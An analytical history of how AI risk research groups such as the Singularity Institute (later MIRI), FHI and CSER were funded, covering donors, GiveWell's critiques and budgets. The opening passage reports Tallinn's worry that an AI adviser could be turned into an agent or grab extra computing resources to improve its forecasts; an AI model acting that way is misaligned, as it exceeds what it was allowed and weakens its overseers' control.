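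Tallinn replied that a programmer could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a simple loop that queries it for the best action and carries it out. Competition would tempt people to do this, because waiting for human approval would slow their system down. He also doubted that the prediction step was harmless, because a program powerful enough to forecast the world might seize more computing resources to improve its forecasts, and Karnofsky had given no mechanism to prevent this.

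Near the end, Tallinn tried to put a number on Karnofsky's position. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99 per cent sure that the first general AI would be an adviser, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 per cent. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7 per cent for the combined probability to reach 99 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the combined probability is about 73 per cent.

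Tallinn's objection to the Google Maps argument was good but did not answer Karnofsky's whole case. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his view, though perhaps close enough. He still thought that limited AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete, and that the whole framework might be wrong. Either possibility alone would make the work useless, so Tallinn could not refute the case by showing that one of them was improbable.

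Tallinn put the chance of general AI within two decades at 10 per cent or more, and Karnofsky did not find this unreasonable. Karnofsky also accepted that even the AI adviser he imagined would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. They mainly disagreed about whether research done in 2011 would still be useful when general AI arrived. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a Less Wrong post, Karnofsky attributes most of the disagreement to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would use AI, rather than to computer science. Tallinn thought their different estimates for the Google Maps scenario were enough to explain the disagreement.

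Four months after his matching challenge with Evans ended, Tallinn also remarked that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing at the time. He wanted it to think about how extra money could expand the search for answers, so he was not telling other donors to stop. But he defended the institute partly because he had found its staff intelligent and immersed in the problem, and partly out of gratitude for something they had already done. One reader of the Less Wrong post noticed the difficulty with this defence. If limited AI could take over the research, then identifying the problem, which the institute had already done, might be 99 per cent of its value.

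The exchange is strong evidence because it took place while Tallinn was giving and his opponent, Karnofsky, pressed him on the details. But the account of their phone call isn't verbatim. Both men edited it, and only their published emails show that one of Tallinn's edits removed a statement from Karnofsky's notes that preventing a very sudden AI takeoff was very important if it could be done. When Karnofsky noticed, Tallinn said he had only been trying to be more precise and offered to restore the point.

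### What each motive would reward

Atkins paid for a bold project, and Thiel later remembered doing the same. Such a donor would have seen it as a failure if the institute had told its donors that building a powerful AI was too dangerous for now and that it would study the problem instead. Donors of this kind want programmers, working software and visible progress, and may leave when the staff become cautious.

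Tallinn could have regarded the same announcement as a sign that his money had been well spent. A donor who gives as insurance against a catastrophe wants the danger to shrink, and does not much care whether the organisation produces anything else. Such a donor should also support several groups, as Tallinn did, in case one is on the wrong track. But almost any work can seem worth funding when the alternative is extinction, so the donor needs some other way to tell useful research from useless research. In 2011 Tallinn relied largely on his opinion of the researchers.

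Other donors may have given mainly out of loyalty to people they knew and a community they belonged to. Such donors would reward persistence and probably keep giving whether the institute wrote software or essays. That helps a small organisation survive a bad year, but it gives the staff little warning when their work is poor. Edwin Evans, who kept giving for years and later chaired MIRI's board, looks like this sort of donor, but his record would look much the same if he had been giving as a form of insurance.

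The Singularity Institute sometimes described its donors' motives itself. When it thanked Evans and eight others in May 2004, it wrote that its donors "realize the extraordinary utility" of its work. Some of them surely did, but this was the description of a charity that wanted to keep their support.

Most donors, including some of the largest, such as Robert Zahra, Brian Cartmell and Jed McCaleb, don't seem to have explained their reasons in as much detail as Thiel and Tallinn did. Donors who give interviews about their philanthropy may differ from those who don't, so Thiel's and Tallinn's views may not represent those of the others. The two men provided only 22 per cent of the money MIRI raised in 2013–14, excluding gifts in kind, so even a complete account of their motives would leave most of that year's giving unexplained.

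## University accounts: how the academic groups were paid for

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, which Ough calls the largest donation in the university's history up to then. It was far larger than anything the Singularity Institute's donors are known to have given, but little of it reached anyone working on AI. The money set up the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), a group of research institutes that included FHI. The School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of Martin's gift.

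The £1.3 million figure comes from a footnote in Sandberg's history, which is the closest thing to a set of accounts for FHI. Most of the other figures come from FHI's achievement reports, which Less Wrong readers found and quoted in 2011 while arguing about where to donate.

### Where a research group gets its money

A group like FHI is legally part of its university, which receives the money, employs the staff and applies its own rules to both. The money can come from four main sources.

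A founding donation lets a group start before it has a track record. It usually leaves the choice of topics fairly open, but the money runs out. After its first three years, FHI relied on the School to extend its funding. The School also expected its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, which Sandberg remembers as helpful.

To win a competitive grant, researchers propose a particular project, which outside reviewers judge against others. The winners must then deliver the reports and papers they promised the funder. The European Union funded FHI's first big project, ENHANCE, with such a grant from 2006 to 2008. Oxford's part was to study the ethics of improving human thinking. FHI's researchers tried to produce the promised work while keeping some time for the questions they cared about more.

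Companies sponsor research on their own problems. Amlin, a reinsurer, wanted to know whether the insurance industry was in danger because so many firms relied on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg found the work useful and indirectly related to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit".

Private gifts can be the most flexible source of funding, but a university can make them hard to give. One American who wanted to donate to FHI found that the only direct method seemed to be for people in Great Britain. From the United States, he would have had to give to a separate organisation and write in FHI's name. He doubted that the money would reach FHI and did not change his existing donation plans.

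A good part of the money, whatever its source, went on things other than salaries. In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute's *Job Announcement* offered a research fellow between £25,889 and £31,840 a year, on a contract ending in June 2009. Carl Shulman, who often commented on FHI's finances on Less Wrong, put the full cost of a two-year research post at about $200,000, including benefits, office space, support services and travel. The salary was probably around half of that. Shulman also listed university and department charges for the use of their facilities, and the cut they took from many grants. For the same $100,000 a year, the Singularity Institute could have paid nearly three researchers at Anna Salamon's salary of $36,000, though it would also have had to house them.

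### FHI's income from 2005 to 2013

Sandberg gives these sums, except that he puts no figure on the European grant.

| Source | Years | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1.3 million | Large questions about humanity's future |
| European Union | 2006–08 | — | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–14 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
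| One private donor, added to that programme | 2012–14 | £225,000 | The same |
| Amlin | 2013–16 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | — |

The Oxford Martin School has published two different dates for the end of its support. *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that direct funding stopped in 2012, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), which announced a later gift, says that the funding continued until 2015. Both could be right if the first date refers to the original grant and the second includes the technology programme.

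In March 2009, Martin also pledged $50 million to match new donations to the School. This was 400 times the cap that Tallinn and Evans set for the Singularity Institute the following year. The matching challenge drew more than 35 applications, according to the James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010*. Some of FHI's second grant may have come through this challenge, but Sandberg's footnote does not connect the two.

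He attributes 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so they don't include the European grant. Perhaps the grant was small, or perhaps the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's partner in the project, held the money.

FHI reported that about half its budget for October 2008 to September 2009 came from the School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists", whom it did not name. One of them gave £161,308. The Bright Horizons Foundation gave £46,072, two other philanthropists gave £22,827 between them, and everyone else gave £780. Donations came to £230,987, so the budget was about £462,000.

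FHI therefore depended on fewer sources than the Singularity Institute. The School and the largest philanthropist provided about 85 per cent of FHI's income that year. Thiel, the Singularity Institute's largest known donor in 2010, gave a third of its donations that year. FHI also got little from small donors, as the £780 shows, but it needed them less because a university group does not have to pass the American public support test.

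Gifts were also unusually high in 2008–09. If private individuals gave £760,000 in the ten years before 2016, they averaged £76,000 a year, and 2008–09 brought in three times that amount. A group whose donations vary this much can't safely rely on them to fund long contracts.

It isn't clear when Tallinn began giving to FHI, or how much he gave. Kahn calls him a prominent donor but gives no sums or dates. In December 2010 Tallinn said he had found nothing like the Singularity Institute on his side of the world. He evidently did not yet think of FHI as an AI risk organisation, so his gifts to it for that purpose probably came later.

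FHI spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget for 2006–07, which was up from £203,665 the year before. David Althaus, one of the Less Wrong readers who studied the reports, wondered whether it could use more money at all. The simplest explanation is that hiring was slow, since FHI was still advertising for a research fellow in 2007. Its reserves later covered only about four months of spending. Open Philanthropy (2017) put the reserves at about £327,000 and spending at around £1 million a year.

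FHI's staff numbers changed little until 2011. Its research staff consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the two years covered by its 2008–10 report, because one fellow was on maternity leave and another, chosen from more than 170 applicants, had only just started. By November 2012 it had seven full-time researchers, more than ever before.

### How much of the money paid for work on AI

FHI did not keep a separate account for AI, so any figure is an estimate. The one below is FHI's income in each period multiplied by the share of its researchers' effort that seems to have gone to AI risk.

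| Period | Income | Share for AI risk | Money for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2005 to 2009 | £1.3 million | 0–10% | Up to £0.13 million |
| 2010–11 | £0.8 million | 25–40% | £0.20–0.32 million |
| 2012–13 | £1.1 million | 40–60% | £0.44–0.66 million |
| Whole period | £3.2 million | 20–35% | £0.64–1.11 million |

The first income figure is the sum of the three annual budgets that FHI reported and a guess of £360,000 for the missing year. The second is based on the assumption that income stayed slightly below its 2008–09 level. The third is two-thirds of the technology programme's £1.2 million plus a quarter of Amlin's £0.9 million and a small allowance for gifts.

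Estimates of the share of FHI's work that concerned AI are rougher. Until 2009 AI was one of several dangers that FHI's members discussed, and hardly any of their academic research was about it. That year Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. By the end of 2012 at least three of its seven researchers (43 per cent) were working mainly on AI: Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey.

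The technology programme also funded work on AI that had little to do with catastrophe. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used some of its money to develop a method of estimating which jobs machines could do, and estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Counting their study as AI risk research would raise the funding total, but would use the term more broadly than usual.

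By this estimate, FHI spent roughly $1 million to $1.5 million on AI risk between 2010 and 2013, at the exchange rate Althaus used for 2008–09. The Singularity Institute spent $3.6 million in those four years, but that included its conferences and much of its rationality training. The institute was probably still the larger funder of AI risk work, although FHI's share was growing quickly.

### The 2011 comparison

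A donor choosing between the two organisations cared more about what they produced than what they spent. Kaj Sotala (2011) compared their output in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. He took FHI's output from its achievement report and collected the Singularity Institute's from its blog, because the Institute had published no equivalent report. He counted only finished work and left out successful fundraising and new hires.

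| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters | 15 |
| Citations | 59 to the journal articles, 15 to a report on brain emulation | 1 |
| Lectures | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Main events | 3 academic meetings | 3 annual Summits and a first one in Australia |
| Online | — | Less Wrong, with over a million visitors |
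| Income | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008) and $628,000 (2009) |

Sotala noticed that one FHI article, on the ethics of cognitive enhancement, had 39 of the 59 citations. A draft had been online since 2006, giving it more time to collect citations, so he also reported a total without it. He credited the Singularity Institute with the roughly one million words of essays Yudkowsky wrote in these years, and thought they might have had more influence than all the papers on both sides, though he had no way to measure this.

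He concluded that FHI's accomplishments seemed "a lot more impressive overall" and that FHI might be the better place for his money, though it focused less on AI. He also noted that both organisations had only about three paid people for much of the time.

A quarter of the Singularity Institute's 2008 income plus three-quarters of its 2009 income gives an estimate of $577,500 for its income over FHI's financial year. FHI had about 23 per cent more money and produced 3.7 times as many papers and chapters. If the two incomes stayed in that proportion, FHI published about three times as much per dollar. But a donor who cared only about AI would count only the work on AI. FHI's lead disappears if all of the Singularity Institute's papers related to AI and less than a third of FHI's did. FHI's share was almost certainly below a third in 2008–10.

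One reader objected that visiting scholars, whom Sotala had listed for both sides, were an input, since they could all have done nothing. Another, replying to praise of the Summits, said that attendance at a public show can't be compared with attendance at an academic meeting because the two have different purposes. Shulman defended the Summits, saying that the last one he had attended, in New York, drew nearly a thousand people, including scientists, investors and talented students.

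Althaus objected that several people at FHI had little interest in existential risk. He gave the example of Eric Mandelbaum, a paid researcher who had written about John Locke's answer to a seventeenth-century puzzle on sight and touch. Shulman estimated that FHI got one researcher as useful as Sandberg or Toby Ord from every two or three it hired. At $200,000 for a two-year post, a donor would pay $400,000 to $600,000 for two years of such a person's work. This figure matters more to a new donor than the average cost of a paper, because FHI already had Bostrom and a new gift would not pay for another researcher like him.

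The best objection was that some of FHI's papers might have appeared without FHI, because academics who join an institute often continue their existing work and adjust it slightly to fit. This applies less to the Singularity Institute, since few universities would have employed Yudkowsky to write his essays.

Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute, called FHI's productivity "rather incredible" and argued that the two organisations complemented each other. FHI could supply credibility and peer-reviewed work, while the Singularity Institute could try unusual projects such as the Harry Potter novel. He had an interest in telling donors that they need not abandon the Singularity Institute, but he was right that counting citations favours an organisation whose job is to write papers.

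### Seed money at Cambridge

CSER was slow to start work despite its famous founders. Tallinn, Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees announced it in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Stephen Hawking soon joined its advisory board, but neither the announcement nor his support provided money to pay a researcher.

Tallinn's seed donation, whose size is not public, paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and time spent applying for more money. It also paid FHI for part of the time of its project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also ran the Cambridge centre. FHI used that money to hire part-time help in Oxford. Tallinn's gift to Cambridge therefore supported a little of FHI's administration, which is another reason the organisations' totals cannot simply be added together.

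In January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme on existential risk. By that summer their proposal had passed two rounds, and a decision was due at the end of the year. CSER expected to hire a full team in the spring of 2014 if the proposal succeeded. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a three-year grant that began only in October 2015 and covered biotechnology and other dangers as well as AI. Up to 2013 CSER was mostly an effort to raise money for research, so its spending adds very little to the total for AI risk.

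### Freedom from donors and from the university

FHI had more freedom from its donors than the Singularity Institute did. Martin promoted FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research, but there is no sign that he chose its topics. At the Singularity Institute, recent major donors held three of the five board seats by 2011. Colleagues constrained FHI more than they did the Singularity Institute, but FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, according to Ough, and the pressure on them to publish in the usual journals weakened over time.

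In the early years, FHI's researchers felt strongly that they had to write papers other academics would recognise. Members of the wider faculty sat on the panels that appointed staff, and Sandberg says this restricted whom FHI could hire. It was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. The Singularity Institute's main researcher was its founder, who had no degree. Oxford would almost certainly not have let FHI give someone without a degree that role, and some donors would have seen such strictness as an advantage.

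In *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a Less Wrong post of November 2012, Stuart Armstrong wrote that unrestricted gifts would let FHI hire more people, give longer contracts, and stop "slavishly following the requirements" of its current grants. He thought this would probably mean more work on AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that standard academic funding was unlikely to pay for the public outreach FHI wanted to do. Both were speaking to potential donors, but their complaint fits FHI's focus on human enhancement in its first years.

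FHI's report for 2008–09 attributes its budget entirely to the School and to philanthropists, and Sandberg's breakdown contains no research grants either. FHI's members may have spent a lot of time on failed applications, or on grants that other parts of the university administered. In either case, competing for grants seems to have taken more of their time and attention than the money it brought in was worth.

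Most of FHI's money was handled by a university, but FHI too depended mainly on rich individuals. Martin's gift and the private donations together made up about 80 per cent of the income in Sandberg's breakdown. FHI was lucky that the richest of these donors had given through an institution, for several years at a time, and did not have to be persuaded again every winter. When that money was committed elsewhere, the researchers' funding was as insecure as that of anyone in California. In November 2012, when FHI was larger than it had ever been, it was paying both Armstrong and Sandberg from its unassigned funds until someone could find a grant for them.

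## Outside assessments: could the work have used more money?

In November 2012, FHI needed another grant to keep paying Armstrong and Sandberg. The Singularity Institute did not name a specific need like this when GiveWell asked it in February 2011 how it would use more money.

GiveWell asked about the institute's room for more funding, meaning how much extra money a charity could put to good use. A research group might employ three good people, have the money to pay them, and know nobody else worth hiring. Even if its work is worth many times what it costs, another $100,000 will achieve little, because it will sit in the bank or pay for something the staff had already judged less useful. Donors should care about how much good the next dollar will do. They tend to assume it will do as much as the average dollar before it, but it may do much less.

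A charity that hands out bed nets can estimate its room for more funding fairly simply, since more money buys more nets until everyone who needs one has one. The estimate is harder for a research group because it depends on whom the group could hire, and its staff may not know that until the right person turns up.

### GiveWell's first two assessments

Holden Karnofsky first gave his opinion publicly on GiveWell's blog in June 2010. He thought advanced AI could bring enormous dangers and benefits, and regretted that many people laughed at the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

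A reader, Paul Crowley, asked how any ordinary charity could compete with one that made human extinction even slightly less likely. Karnofsky agreed with the point taken literally, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and a reason to donate. He had discussed many proposals for reducing such risks and was not convinced that any helped humanity survive more than everyday good works did. He also distrusted arguments for these charities that would sound equally good whatever the facts about the project and its staff. Another reader asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent extinction caused it instead.

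These doubts were about whether the work did any good, a question that has to be answered before asking how much more money it could use. A charity has no room for more funding if its spending is useless, even though it can always find ways to spend money.

In February 2011 Karnofsky asked the institute's staff whether substantially more money would let them do substantially more. They said they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they could imagine some uses for it. Vassar wanted to start a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as diet. The staff hoped the group would show that they were good at weighing evidence, but it might have been separate from the institute. They were also thinking about better living and working space. Once they had the right theory and team, a project to build a Friendly AI could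 cost several million dollars a year.

This was a weak case for giving in 2011, because the panel had little to do with AI and the expensive project needed a team that did not yet exist. Karnofsky concluded that the institute was not yet asking him to recommend it to new donors. He was still wondering whether to rate it, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold", meaning that current donors should continue but others should not start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

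He told the staff that he wanted to see impressive achievements, such as patents, publications or commercial products. They were trying to publish more, but worried that publishing useful knowledge about building general AI might help someone else build a dangerous one. Their worry was reasonable, but it left donors with even less evidence for judging the work.

Some of the institute's sympathisers were disappointed too. In the Less Wrong thread *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one feared that because the institute lacked a plan, GiveWell would rate it lower and it would then have less money to expand. Another answered that the institute could not grow like a health programme and just needed enough money to "snap up the right people". A third found this plausible but wanted examples. The institute could have described visiting fellows who had done good work but whom it could not afford to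 employ, which would have been a good answer because it connects a sum of money to a person and a piece of work.

The following winter Louie Helm, by then the institute's development director, complained that Karnofsky had not really interviewed the institute. Helm compared interviewing Jasen Murray, who had been running a student programme, to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Helm believed that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself and that nobody in charge had seen the notes.

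Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar, the president, who put him in touch with Murray. Another member of the group and a donor were in the room. Murray then asked Karnofsky to send the notes to Vassar and Willey, the chief operating officer, and both sent corrections, which he included. Helm thanked him and said he had not known any of this.

The interview was probably a fair account of the institute's position in early 2011, although Murray may well have been the wrong person to ask about budgets. The president had chosen him, and neither the president nor the chief operating officer corrected the statement that the institute had no immediate plans for more money. Tallinn wanted the institute to do more, but that May he also thought it had enough money for its current work.

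### The plan for another $500,000

MIRI published a strategic plan on 26 August 2011. The announcement, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), described the plan as part of an effort to be more transparent. MIRI has since marked the plan as obsolete.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) sets out what the institute would do with two levels of income. If fundraising stayed steady, it would keep the Summit going, redesign its website and invite another four to eight research associates. Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to research on Friendly AI. If fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed there, the institute would also:

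- hire two more full-time researchers;
- run a two-week summer programme for students who had done very well in mathematics or computing competitions;
- offer large cash prizes for solving important problems;
- take in tenured professors during their sabbaticals;
- hold workshops, perhaps with FHI.

This was much better than the answer in February, but the plan doesn't give the cost of any item. Going by the salaries staff had given Karnofsky, two researchers would together have cost $72,000 at Salamon's salary or $160,000 at Yudkowsky's. Leaving aside payroll taxes and office space, at least two-thirds of the extra money would then have gone to other things. Prizes are also weak evidence of room for more funding, because a charity can make them any size and doesn't spend the money if nobody solves the problem.

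In January 2012 a reader of GiveWell's blog asked whether Karnofsky had changed his mind since 2010. He had not, and wrote that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in spelling this out for him. He had offered Helm another conversation on the subject and promised to publish the notes.

### Karnofsky's advice to donors in 2012

GiveWell had mostly looked at areas such as international aid, but by 2012 it had started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any cause. In May that year Karnofsky explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought reducing the risk of global catastrophe was a promising cause for donors, but he disagreed that people who care about a cause should support an organisation just because no one else is working on it.

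Karnofsky suggested that donors wanting to support this cause use a donor-advised fund. In such a fund, a donor pays money into an account at a public charity, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go. He proposed putting "existential risk" in the fund's name to show that money was waiting for a good organisation. One person could set up the fund for several donors.

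He thought withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it, because the staff would have a reason to improve and the money would still be available for someone else if they did not. He also believed their approach to AI might increase the danger, in which case extra money could do harm. Still, he thought there was a stronger case for the institute having some funding than for it having more.

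Karnofsky criticised how the institute handled money in a part of the post that a reader republished for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. The 2009 theft equalled 22 per cent of that year's $541,080 budget, and he called it a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He had seen no satisfactory public explanation of it.

He also thought the institute spent most of its time on things other than its stated purpose, such as Less Wrong posts and rationality training. He found the goals in its strategic plan either very basic, like a new website, or very vague, like publishing more papers, so a donor could not use them to tell whether last year's money had achieved much. But he had a good impression of the new leaders, Muehlhauser and Helm, and expected some improvement.

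The weakest part of his advice was the claim about incentives. One Less Wrong reader asked why the institute had not already fixed its problems. If it lacked money or ability, the reader argued, losing donations would not help. If its staff were mistaken, arguing with them would be better, and might show that the critic was wrong instead. This is a good objection to withholding money as a punishment, but it has less force against saving the money for a better organisation.

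Another reader asked how likely such an organisation was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors waited. CSER's founders announced it six months later, but it did not receive its large Templeton grant until 2015. A donor who followed Karnofsky's advice would soon have had another organisation to fund, but not yet much research to pay for.

There is no sign that many donors followed it. The institute's donations rose by about half between 2011 and 2012. Some of that was for CFAR, and donations might have risen more without the criticism, but Karnofsky's post clearly did not cause a collapse.

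### The institute's reply

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. The institute pointed him to three pieces totaling 13,940 words. The most relevant to donors is Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012).

Muehlhauser, the executive director, accepted many of the complaints about the organisation's past. He said research was lacking because, until very recently, there had not been enough money or interest to form a Friendly AI team. A team, he said, would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough people who were both very good at mathematics and worried about AI. The institute had therefore concentrated on building a community that could provide the money and the people.

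He wrote that two former employees had stolen the money, whereas the tax return mentions one contractor. Earlier in 2012 the institute had won judgments ordering both to repay all of it, and it had recovered several thousand dollars. It had closed some of its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and a treasurer from outside the staff and board now regularly checked the rest. This answered Karnofsky's request for an explanation fairly well, but three years late.

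He objected to donor-advised funds because the charity that holds the account does not legally have to follow the donor's wishes, and because he thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it. The institute already had donors, staff and experience of working on a subject that many people associated with science fiction. He admitted that it also had a somewhat bad reputation, which a new organisation would not inherit, and that it should probably close if someone started a more effective and equally flexible organisation.

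Karnofsky replied that such an account was easy to open with Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity, and doubted any of them would refuse to send money to a charity like the institute. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed. His other objection was stronger, because replacing an organisation is slow and most of the people who knew the subject already worked for the institute or FHI. But it justified giving to the institute only if reform was likely to succeed.

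### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

Some supporters argued that if extinction is bad enough, even a badly run charity with a tiny chance of preventing it is a better choice than a good charity working on anything else. If they were right, none of these questions would have mattered.

Muehlhauser quotes an estimate by Nick Bostrom. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at any time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. If a gift of $500,000 lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, it would save 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 10,000 lives on average, at $50 each. If it lowered the chance by one in a billion, the cost would be five cents per life.

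As with the supporters' estimates on Less Wrong, nobody could measure the probability. The argument also applies equally to any group that claims to prevent extinction, however incompetent. By this reasoning, the institute would always have had room for more funding.

Karnofsky called this a form of "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had described in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number so large that, multiplied by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth, it outweighs the five dollars. Most people think paying him would be foolish, but it is hard to say why.

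In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, argued that low odds alone do not make something a Pascal's mugging. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can still be reasonable. A one in 10 million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce that risk by one in a billion on average. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that.

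With seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction saves seven lives on average. A lifetime of gifts to a good health charity could plausibly save more, so Beckstead's figure makes the donations look exceptionally good only if people who do not yet exist also count. He also acknowledged as a weakness that millions of other people vote, whereas few work to prevent extinction, though he was not sure whether this mattered.

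Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. His objection applied when he could tell only that the probability seemed very low, and could not think of a number small enough to justify refusing. Beckstead replied that people can often set a minimum without knowing the exact odds. He could not say how likely copper was to do very well as an investment over 30 years, but he would put the chance above one in a thousand. Karnofsky could not set such a minimum for the institute's success, but he agreed that someone who confidently put the chance of success above 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion.

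Karnofsky later tried to make the intuition more precise. He argued that a donor should combine a charity's estimate of its own impact with a prior expectation of what charities usually achieve, and give the estimate less weight when the evidence for it is weaker. Shulman accepted the principle but criticised Karnofsky's example priors because they made extreme results so improbable that they would more or less have ruled out successes like the eradication of smallpox. Shulman was right that a few charitable projects have done vastly more good than the rest, but a donor still needed evidence that the institute was likely to be one of them.

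When Karnofsky rejected the argument in the 2011 interview, the institute's staff agreed and said that they did not use it themselves, though others might on their behalf. In his reply, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute claimed the probability of a large impact was "not tiny". However, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met relied mainly on the infinitesimal chance of such an impact.

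By rejecting this defence, the institute accepted that its ability and plans mattered. If a donor doubted that it had anyone to hire, the institute could not reply that the stakes were large.

### Money or people

A reader of Karnofsky's critique asked whether money or competence was the main limit on the institute's work. The institute's accounts give a rough indication, because an organisation short of money usually spends what it gets. The figures below leave out gains from selling assets, including the sale of the Summit.

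| Year | Income without asset sales | Left after spending | Share unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $270,229 | 30% |
| 2011 | $946,356 | −$9,388 | −1% |
| 2012 | $1,301,622 | −$12,477 | −1% |
| 2013 | $1,356,577 | $654,484 | 48% |

When the staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money, they had just ended a year with almost a third of their income unspent. This fits the view that a lack of people and plans limited the work in early 2011.

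Muehlhauser's description of the institute he joined that April supports the same view. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he became executive director. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience, and solved most problems by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had dealt with the problem before, and doing what they said.

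Yudkowsky claimed that the recent improvements required more funding than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, pointing out that many had cost very little and that others had cost less than some of the institute's past spending, such as renting apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. He was probably right about most of the individual changes, since phoning an adviser, for example, costs almost nothing.

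Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame the institute's difficulties on a lack of funding. He wrote that he had been unable to run the institute and knew it, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. By his account, it survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks, such as paying him to stay on well before anyone knew he would become director. The staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that they wanted a surplus for this sort of purpose. Paying people on that basis is still an expensive way to find a manager, and one commenter doubted that the institute had been looking for one.

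By the summer of 2012 money had become a more serious limit. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser (2012) reviewed each of the plan's goals. He wished he had the money to hire a researcher to continue a series on AI risk and strategy. He had dropped plans for videos and for articles on other websites because they were not worth the cost at the current level of funding. A planned Summit in Europe lost its financing, and one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser warned that the institute would not complete its reforms unless fundraising improved within three to six months.

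He was asking for donations at the end of the post, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But his claim is consistent with the accounts, which show that the institute spent slightly more than its ordinary income in both 2011 and 2012. The institute had also found people to pay, hiring nearly a dozen remote researchers since the plan came out, a few of them full-time. It published more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

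The institute's past management caused part of the shortage. Muehlhauser thought it was not worth applying for grants until the institute had been "fixed up", and complained that donors found organisational reform unexciting even though it took time and money. The institute therefore needed money to make the reforms that would help it raise more. Following Karnofsky's advice to withhold funds would have made those reforms harder, although it would also have protected donors if they failed.

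Money was no longer tight in 2013, when MIRI dropped most of its work other than research and left nearly half its income unspent. The surplus is weaker evidence of a shortage of people than it looks, because McCaleb's $525,000 gift probably arrived late in the year. Without it, MIRI would have had about $129,000 left over.

In April 2014 MIRI set out to raise $1.7 million by the following March, and claimed that it could spend much more on its most valuable work than it could have a year earlier. It now had three full-time researchers on Friendly AI and several more people it might hire if it had the money. About 25 people had done well at its workshops and wanted to come back, and it had about 40 promising new applicants. It had also published descriptions of several unsolved problems, so outsiders could see what a new researcher would work on.

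This is close to the answer the Less Wrong reader wanted in 2011, though MIRI did not name the candidates or say what each would cost. It also implies that MIRI could not have used as much money well in early 2013, which supports Karnofsky's earlier doubts. The target was 8 per cent more than MIRI had raised in the previous twelve months, but almost two and a half times what it had spent in 2013.

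MIRI also began 2014 with about $1.78 million in net assets, so it could have hired several researchers without raising more money. It had some reason to wait for more donations, because a mathematician giving up a university career will want to know that the salary can last more than a couple of years.

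## Comparisons over time: did the donors change the work?

In 2000 the Singularity Institute aimed to build a superintelligence. By 2014, renamed MIRI, it was writing mathematical papers on making such a machine safe. In between, it ran a conference, housed visiting fellows and taught people to reason better. Over the same years its main source of money changed from its founders to Thiel and a few other rich backers, and then to a somewhat wider group. The timing alone doesn't show that the changes in funding caused the changes in the work.

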